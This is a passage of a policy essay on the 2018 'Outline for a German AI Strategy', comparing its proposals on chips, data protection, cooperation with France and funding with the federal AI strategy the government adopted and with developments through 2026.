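The outline's hardware chapter mostly warns about Europe's weak position in graphics processors (GPUs). Deep learning depends on these chips, which can perform many calculations at the same time. American producers dominated the market in 2018, and Chinese ones were catching up fast. Europe had a few companies, such as ARM and the British startup Graphcore, but according to the outline it had no truly competitive supplier.

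Many European companies rented computing power from Google, Amazon and other American cloud providers instead of buying such chips. Harhoff and colleagues see no problem in this as long as the service stays available and affordable. But they worry that the largest technology companies, which can afford huge systems of their own, have an advantage over startups and universities.

The Outline for a German AI Strategy gives the Chinese telecoms supplier ZTE as an example of what could go wrong. In April 2018 the US Department of Commerce stopped American companies from selling ZTE chips, optics, storage and antenna technology. It had found that ZTE responded inadequately to American measures over its breaches of the sanctions on Iran, and had lied to the authorities. President Trump then linked the ban to the trade conflict with China. The Outline concluded that Washington might use technology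 exports as leverage in future disputes, and that the EU would be very vulnerable.

ZTE was a special case because it had broken American rules, and a law-abiding German company had less to fear. But the concern in the Outline was the link to trade policy, and obeying the law does not protect a company from that. The concern was reasonable, which makes the lack of a remedy more surprising. The Outline says that a strategy must secure access to critical hardware in the medium and long term, but not whether Germany should build chip factories, stockpile processors, finance a public cloud or negotiate guarantees with the United States. The costs of these options differ by billions of euros.

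By late 2026 Europe had far more computing power but still depended on American chips. The German supercomputer JUPITER ranked fifth in the world that November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), and a second European system in the same class is due in 2027. Telekom is spending almost €250 million to double the number of Nvidia chips at a data centre in Munich, which will bring it to 20 megawatts. The retail company Schwarz Group wants to invest €5.6 billion in a data centre in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern that would reach 240 megawatts by 2033 if the authorities approve it, according to Hesse's *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

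In July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026), the EU and member states are to provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, but only about €1 billion was firmly committed, and the chips will still come from America.

German companies have been wary. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, set conditions for taking part because he expected too little of the capacity to be used under the tender's terms. Vodafone and the web host Ionos left a consortium around the construction company Hochtief in early December, according to Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026).

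The new data centres solve part of the problem that the Outline for a German AI Strategy described. A German company can now rent computing power from a German provider if an American cloud service becomes unavailable or too expensive. The centres would not help much against an export ban like the one on ZTE, because their existing chips would keep running but nobody could replace or add to them. Telekom's centre is also due to use chips from the Dresden startup Sparxity, though Nvidia supplies the current expansion.

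### Law, ethics and safety

On regulation, Harhoff and colleagues start from the principle that technology has to fit Europe's laws and values. They see no need to begin the ethical debate from scratch, because existing law already covers much of what AI does. They want the government to make sure that developers and users obey this law, and they want society to openly discuss the conflicts that are new.

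The 2018 Outline for a German AI Strategy treats GDPR as open to revision. It calls for lawmakers to clarify quickly how GDPR applies to automated systems, and for continued monitoring of its effects and costs. Under this proposal, lawmakers would strengthen GDPR if it protects people too little and change any rule that is expensive and does little for privacy. This is compatible with the principle that technology must fit the law, as long as the value of privacy stays fixed and only the means of protecting it can change. In practice, it is hard to separate the value from the means, because a company that finds a rule burdensome will usually also say that it protects nobody.

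Harhoff and colleagues report a legal dispute over the "right to explanation" without taking a side. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require companies to give people information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed over whether someone refused a loan, for example, could demand an explanation of that particular decision or only a general description of the system.

The Outline for a German AI Strategy is more confident about technical solutions. It says that developers can build legal requirements and ethical principles directly into code, and therefore expresses hope that verifiable privacy and transparency could become a European selling point. This is plausible for some rules. For example, a program can delete records after 30 days, and an outside auditor can check that it does. Fairness is much harder to build into code, because people first have to agree on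 what it means. A selling point also needs customers who will pay for it, and the Outline offers no evidence that they exist.

The Outline also calls for ordinary citizens to be able to try AI through online platforms and simple demonstrations in schools and hacker spaces, and for the government to set aside money for this. According to the Outline, the public will accept the technology only if society as a whole is involved. As an example of AI that serves consumers, it cites the use of machine learning by the British organisation Which? to predict prices in 18 product categories so that people could choose when to buy.

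The outline has very little on the safety of advanced AI. Apart from security requirements for data and sensitive projects, the subject appears mainly in a box on two American organisations. One is the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies rights, labour, bias, and safety in critical infrastructure. The other is OpenAI, then a non-profit, which the outline describes as working on safe and powerful "Artificial General Intelligence". The outline recommends principles in OpenAI's charter as food for thought, without specifying which.

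This is a pity, because one of those principles conflicts with the tone of the outline. In its charter, OpenAI warned that the late stages of development could become a competitive race without enough time for safety precautions. Harhoff and colleagues also describe a global race, but they worry that Germany is losing it. They do not ask what would happen if the systems became hard to control or easy to misuse, or whether a German strategy should fund research on this. Many people would have found the question remote in 2018, but Harhoff and colleagues had read enough about it to include the box.

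EU law has since settled some of these matters. In a February 2025 case about an automated credit check, the European Court of Justice ruled that the person concerned can demand an understandable explanation of how the company used their data to reach its result. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but lawmakers amended it in July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 if the AI is part of a product. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the necessary standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

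The EU is still negotiating changes to the GDPR. In October 2026 the member states agreed that companies should be able to train AI on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", while people keep a right to object (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany voted against the overall position, partly because it had wanted an assessment of the effects first. The member states' position keeps the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027.

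### France and foreign takeovers

The authors consider Germany too small to compete alone but expect EU-wide coordination to take time, so they propose starting with France. Other member states could join later. The German coalition agreement already provided for joint AI research, and the French government was keen.

The outline says that France and Germany should now turn good intentions into concrete cooperation, but it does not propose a project, a budget or an institution. The planned ELLIS network, which it describes in its chapter on research, was an obvious candidate, and a Franco-German pool for machine data would have been another possibility. The outline does praise how France prepared its strategy. Cédric Villani's team consulted experts from around the world and held public events all over the country, which the outline credits with starting a wide debate and advertising France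 to researchers.

The Outline also recommends that Germany raise its main ideas with the EU, including data pools, support for smaller companies and ethics. This is almost necessary for the pools, because data protection rules and much of competition law come from the EU, and a German pool would need European approval of its design sooner or later.

The outline's last proposal concerns foreign buyers. The United States, China and Russia protect technology companies that they consider strategically important, and the outline says that the EU can no longer avoid the subject. It argues that if China denies European companies fair access to its market and severely restricts takeovers of Chinese firms, Chinese companies should not have open access to advanced European technology. The outline also calls for better protection against industrial espionage, with stricter IT security rules for especially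 critical projects.

The rule resembles the one for data pools, since in both cases those who give no access get none. It could put pressure on China to open its market, which a general ban on takeovers would not do. But a pool loses little by turning a company away, whereas a blocked sale costs the European founders and investors money, even though they have no influence over Chinese policy. The rule would do little about American buyers if the United States counts as an open market. That would leave much of the Outline's complaint about the early sale of successful startups unaddressed, and the companies on which Europe depends, according to the hardware chapter, are mostly American.

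## What the government adopted and what followed

### From July to November 2018

The federal cabinet adopted its *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (German Federal Government, 2018) on 18 July 2018, about two months after SNV published the outline in German. The key points already contained many of the later measures, including new AI professorships, more research centres, a fund for growing technology companies and a research network with France. But the government attached no numbers to these measures, and it expected the ministries to pay for anything extra out of their own budgets. Three weeks before the cabinet's decision, Harhoff and Heumann (2018) had called in Handelsblatt for massive funding, which the key points did not provide.

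The government then consulted associations and institutions online and discussed the key points with experts, including at a forum on research in Berlin on 13 September. The cabinet adopted the finished strategy on 15 November, according to Bundesregierung (2018), a letter from the economics minister to the upper house of parliament. The ministries for research, economics and labour had written it together.

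The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) provides for about €3 billion from 2018 to 2025. As a first step, the federal budget for 2019 set aside €500 million for 2019 and the following years. The government expected business, science and the federal states to add at least as much again.

The government wanted to create at least 100 additional AI professorships and a national network of at least twelve research centres and application hubs. French and German institutes would form a "virtual centre". AI trainers at existing advice centres would contact at least 1,000 Mittelstand companies a year. The government also promised better incentives for companies to share data voluntarily.

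### €27 million and €375 million

The €3 billion averages €375 million a year over eight years. That is almost 14 times the €27 million a year that Harhoff and colleagues estimated the federal government was spending at the time, but the two figures measure different things.

The €27 million covers the research ministry's machine-learning programmes and its contract with the DFKI. The €375 million also had to pay for start-up support, advice to companies, and projects on work and the environment. Some of this money was not new, because the government wrote that its financial plan already included the cost of some measures and that part of the total would come from a general increase in research spending. The €375 million was also planned for years whose budgets parliament had not yet passed, whereas the €27 million figure came from programmes already under way.

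The research ministry's project funding for AI and data science is a somewhat better baseline. It rose from €66 million in 2013 to €92 million in 2017, according to *Zur Forschungsförderung Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2018). The planned €375 million is about four times the 2017 figure, though this still compares one ministry's research projects with a programme for the whole government.

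The same paper reports that a search of the federal funding database found 10 programmes for "artificial intelligence" and 62 for "Industrie 4.0", the German term for networked manufacturing, so the count depends heavily on the label. The federal government clearly intended to increase AI spending substantially, but nobody could calculate by how much.

### The proposals compared

The table compares the outline's main proposals with the federal strategy. "Not a headline measure" means that the proposal is not in the strategy's summary, which lists the government's most important measures. It may still appear in the detailed chapters.

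| Proposal in the outline | Result | Federal strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Much more money for research | Adopted | About €3 billion up to 2025, not only for research |
| An ecosystem instead of single methods | Adopted | Guiding idea of the research chapter |
| "100 returnees" programme | Altered | At least 100 professorships, plus help for German experts returning from abroad |
| AI centres at Fachhochschulen | Altered | At least twelve centres and hubs; AI trainers at existing Mittelstand centres |
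| Laboratories for smaller firms | Adopted | Help with test beds |
| Data pools open only to contributors, with tiered prices | Altered | Incentives for voluntary sharing; a cloud platform |
| Research on anonymisation and synthetic data | Adopted | Funding for both |
| More venture capital, with public funds focused on AI | Altered | New funding for venture capital and venture debt; a Tech Growth Fund |
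| Secure access to critical hardware | Altered | Control over critical components; joint development of chips and software |
| Quick clarification of GDPR, and changes where it works badly | Altered | Joint guidelines with data-protection authorities |
| Cooperation with France | Adopted | Joint research funding and a "virtual centre" |
| Milestones and indicators | Altered | Some numerical targets, mostly for what the government provides |
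| Training for "AI architects" | Not a headline measure | |
| Restrictions on technology purchases by Chinese firms if China stays closed | Not a headline measure | |

The government agreed with Harhoff and colleagues on most of the aims but often chose different means, most clearly on data. Both wanted companies to share more of it, but instead of pools reserved for contributors, the government promised only unspecified "incentives" in its summary. Voluntary sharing does not solve the free-rider problem unless the incentive is large enough to make up for what a company gives away.

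The government set a more ambitious goal for hardware than the outline did. Harhoff and colleagues wanted German researchers to have secure access to powerful chips, whereas the government wanted critical hardware and software to be under German or European control, with no dependence on third parties. It proposed to keep and expand Europe's skills in microelectronics and to develop chips and software together. These measures were sensible but far too small for the goal, and Europe still depended on American AI chips in 2026.

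The difference between the outline and the government on data protection is partly one of attitude. Harhoff and colleagues saw GDPR as the beginning of a debate and were ready to tighten or loosen it. In July the government had called GDPR a reliable legal framework for innovation, and in November it invited data-protection authorities and business associations to a round table to develop guidelines for compliance. Guidelines can reduce legal uncertainty, one of the outline's concerns, but they cannot fix a rule that works badly. The government did leave open changing other rules, for example to make AI systems more transparent.

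The strategy is clearly more concrete than the outline only on cooperation with France. The government planned yearly calls for joint basic research, each on a particular subfield or application. It also planned joint doctorates, summer schools and staff exchanges, and industry clusters in which the two countries might share test sites and data sets.

A large part of the strategy has no counterpart in the outline. Harhoff and colleagues had deliberately set employment aside, but the labour ministry co-wrote the strategy. In it, the government promised to protect the right of works councils to a say when companies introduce AI, and to set up regional centres for research on work. It also wanted 50 flagship applications for the environment and climate, and planned research on nursing robots, satellites and disaster response.

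### "Straggler" or "extremely well positioned"?

Harhoff and colleagues wrote that Germany had recognised important trends too late and become a "straggler". In the German version, they demanded that the strategy name the country's weaknesses "schonungslos" (unsparingly). The government wrote in its summary that Germany was "extremely well positioned in many areas of AI". It also described the DFKI as the world's largest research institute dedicated to AI, with more than 70 spin-offs.

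The two judgements are closer than they sound. Harhoff and colleagues acknowledged Germany's traditional strength in basic AI research. Their criticisms concerned machine learning and how little German companies did with AI. The government admitted that most companies, especially smaller ones, had no experience with AI, and that industry could often offer researchers better conditions than public institutions. It also changed its description of Germany's position in AI research from "excellent" in the English version of July to "very good" in that of November.

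But the government did not admit in the summary or the research chapter that research policy had been slow, which was the outline's main criticism. Governments seldom make such admissions, but the omission matters because a ministry that does not think it reacted too slowly has little reason to change. The government did promise to review its funding procedures and develop "more agile" ones, so some officials may have accepted the criticism without wanting to put it in writing.

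### Did the outline influence the strategy?

The best evidence is at the start of the strategy's research chapter, where the government argues that nobody can reliably predict how AI research will develop over the next few years. It concludes that it should build a "broad-based, dynamic ecosystem for AI" rather than bet on particular methods or uses.

Harhoff and colleagues had made the same argument in the same order in May. Their German phrase for the ecosystem is "eines dynamischen und breit aufgestellten KI-Ökosystems". The strategy's "broad-based, dynamic" translates this more closely than the "dynamic and diverse" in the outline's own English version, which suggests the government's translator was working from a German sentence very similar to the outline's.

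The passage was also new, since the research chapter of the key points does not mention an ecosystem. The word appears in the chapter on transfer to business, but the idea there is narrower than the outline's. The government calls for an "ecosystematic approach" covering the whole value chain and for more regional clusters like the "AI ecosystems already in place".

In September, Heumann and Zahn (2018) nevertheless wrote in *Erfolgsmessung von KI-Strategien* that the key points had taken up SNV's demand for a strong AI ecosystem. Heumann co-wrote the outline and had an interest in its success. The claim fits the November strategy better than it fits the key points.

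In its key points of July 2018, the government listed its sources: a forum on autonomous systems that had reported in March 2017, the meeting of experts at the chancellery in May 2018, and preparatory work in the ministries. The outline is not among them. However, the German version introduces the list with "unter anderem" ("among other things"), which the English version leaves out, so the list was not meant to be complete.

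Other groups wanted similar things. The KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, published its own list of problems and measures in June 2018. It complained that Europe put too little money into risky "moonshot" projects and that established companies were reluctant to buy from AI start-ups. Its board included Jörg Bienert and Rasmus Rothe, both of whom the outline thanks for their help, so the association was not entirely independent of the outline. Harhoff could also advise the government directly as chairman of the EFI, so it is impossible to tell from outside how much he achieved in that role and how much through the outline.

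It seems likely that someone who worked on the research chapter had the outline, or another text based on it, to hand. This is evidence that the outline influenced the wording and perhaps how officials thought about research funding, but much weaker evidence that it influenced decisions. The outline's most distinctive ideas, such as the rules for data pools and the AI architects, did not become headline measures. Its ideas that did, such as more money and cooperation with France, had many other supporters. The number 100 appears in both the returnee programme and the promise of professorships, but this is weak evidence of influence because 100 is a round number.

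### Targets that someone can check

Heumann and Zahn developed the outline's call for milestones and indicators into a scheme that separates government inputs from results.

Input indicators describe the government's own measures. They can be quantitative, like the amount of research funding, or qualitative, like new rules that make grants less bureaucratic. Output indicators show whether anything has improved. The number of AI patents is a quantitative example, and quality standards for AI are a qualitative one. If a government doubled its grants and the number of good AI papers stayed the same, only the input indicator would show success.

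Heumann and Zahn criticised the key points for setting no measurable goals, a weakness they also saw in earlier German digital strategies. They found the strategies of China, the United States, Britain, France, Finland and the European Commission not much better, with many vague measures, few budget figures and even fewer output targets. The exceptions were China, which had specified how much AI should contribute to its economy, and Britain, which had set targets for training AI scientists and attracting foreign experts.

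The Outline for a German AI Strategy called for the government to pay an independent research institute to measure the state of the German AI ecosystem, follow technical trends and publish the results regularly. It also warned against treating indicators as ends in themselves, and pointed out that whatever is counted must be defined, so a government that promises more AI professorships has to decide what qualifies as one.

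The final strategy answered part of this criticism. The government now defined AI, saying it would concentrate on systems that solve specific problems, in five fields ranging from machine-based proofs to robotics. It also gave figures, but those for money, professorships and research centres all measure inputs. So does the figure of 1,000 companies a year, since a company contacted by an AI trainer may never go on to use AI. The 50 environmental applications come closest to an output target, although the number alone would not show whether they helped the environment. The summary gives no measure for the strategy's larger ambitions, such as making "AI made in Germany" a globally recognised quality mark. The government promised an international advisory council to evaluate the research centres, a narrower task than the independent monitoring that Heumann and Zahn had in mind.

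### Reactions

Business and research organisations were mostly pleased. Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, had welcomed the key points in September in its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten der Bundesregierung für eine Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018). Just before the cabinet's decision in November, Bitkom (2018) praised the government for wanting to speed up but asked for more concrete measures. The Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft's *Helmholtz begrüßt die neue Strategie der Bundesregierung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018) also welcomed the strategy. The association runs large public research centres, which stood to benefit from the €3 billion for AI.

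The journalists Fanta and Kurz (2018) were less impressed. In *Eckpunkte für neue KI-Strategie*, they treated the key points as a response to hype and highlighted the plan to make public data available for commercial use.

The AfD, the FDP and the Greens each submitted a motion in parliament, and the education and research committee considered the three together in its report (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung*). The liberal FDP wanted a strategy focused on results. Its motion, published shortly before the government adopted the strategy, praised France for its clarity, its €1.5 billion and its decision to put one person in charge (Deutscher Bundestag 2018).

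### What followed

Progress was slow at first. In early 2019, Bitkom asked the government to fill at least 20 of the 100 professorships by the end of the year. In November, the government reported that it had advertised 30 (Bundesregierung, 2019). According to the same report, there were 192 AI-focused professorships as of February, and universities were planning 22 more. A hundred new ones would therefore increase the number by about half.

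Bitkom (2019) called the first year disappointing and said the money had almost no effect. It also described the funding as a modest €500 million a year, but the government had set aside that sum in total for 2019 and the following years.

Members of parliament also worried about coordination. A question published by the Deutscher Bundestag shows that they asked what advantage the government saw in dividing AI policy among twelve ministries. The government referred them to the update it was planning for 2020.

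In 2020 the government raised planned AI funding from €3 billion to €5 billion as part of its economic stimulus package, according to the KI Bundesverband (2023). Over the same eight years, this would come to €625 million a year. The Bundesregierung's *Fortschreibung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) followed in December. It now referred to "AI Made in Europe" and aimed to strengthen AI ecosystems in Germany and abroad so that more people would use the technology. Bitkom (2020) complained, as Heumann and Zahn had two years earlier, that the update listed many projects without clear priorities or targets for judging their success.

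In 2023 the research ministry (BMBF) published its *Aktionsplan Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), which it expressly did not intend as a new strategy. It put its AI budget at more than €1.6 billion for that parliamentary term. In its *Pressemitteilung zur Veröffentlichung des Aktionsplans KI des Bundesministeriums für Bildung und Forschung* (2023), the KI Bundesverband objected that the ministry had published only a short table of totals, without showing how much each measure would receive. The association suspected that the ministry was counting projects that had little to do with AI. Outsiders still could not work out what Germany was spending on AI, a problem Harhoff and colleagues had met in 2018, before the national strategy.

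The association also said that Germany had enough good strategy papers but was failing to carry them out. The complaint is fair, but without detailed figures it is hard to tell which measures the government has failed to carry out and which have not worked.

The OECD eventually published an outside evaluation that compared Germany's AI ecosystem with those of other countries and assessed progress on the strategy, using data and interviews with people from the field. Heumann and Zahn had wanted such assessments to appear regularly, so that a government could correct course in time.

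The current federal government has gone further than its predecessors in setting targets. In the AI roadmap of its Hightech Agenda Deutschland, it aims for 10 percent of economic output to be AI-based by 2030. The roadmap also has dated milestones and initial examples of indicators and target values. One milestone is to set up test centres and real-world laboratories for AI by 2028, similar to what the outline proposed for the Mittelstand in 2018.

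The 10 percent target is an output target of the kind Heumann and Zahn had found in China's strategy. Its weakness is that "AI-based" value can be counted in several ways. If a carmaker uses AI to check its welds, the government could count the full value of the car, the value of the inspection, or only the money the company saves. Germany might easily reach 10 percent using the first method but would probably fall far short using the last.
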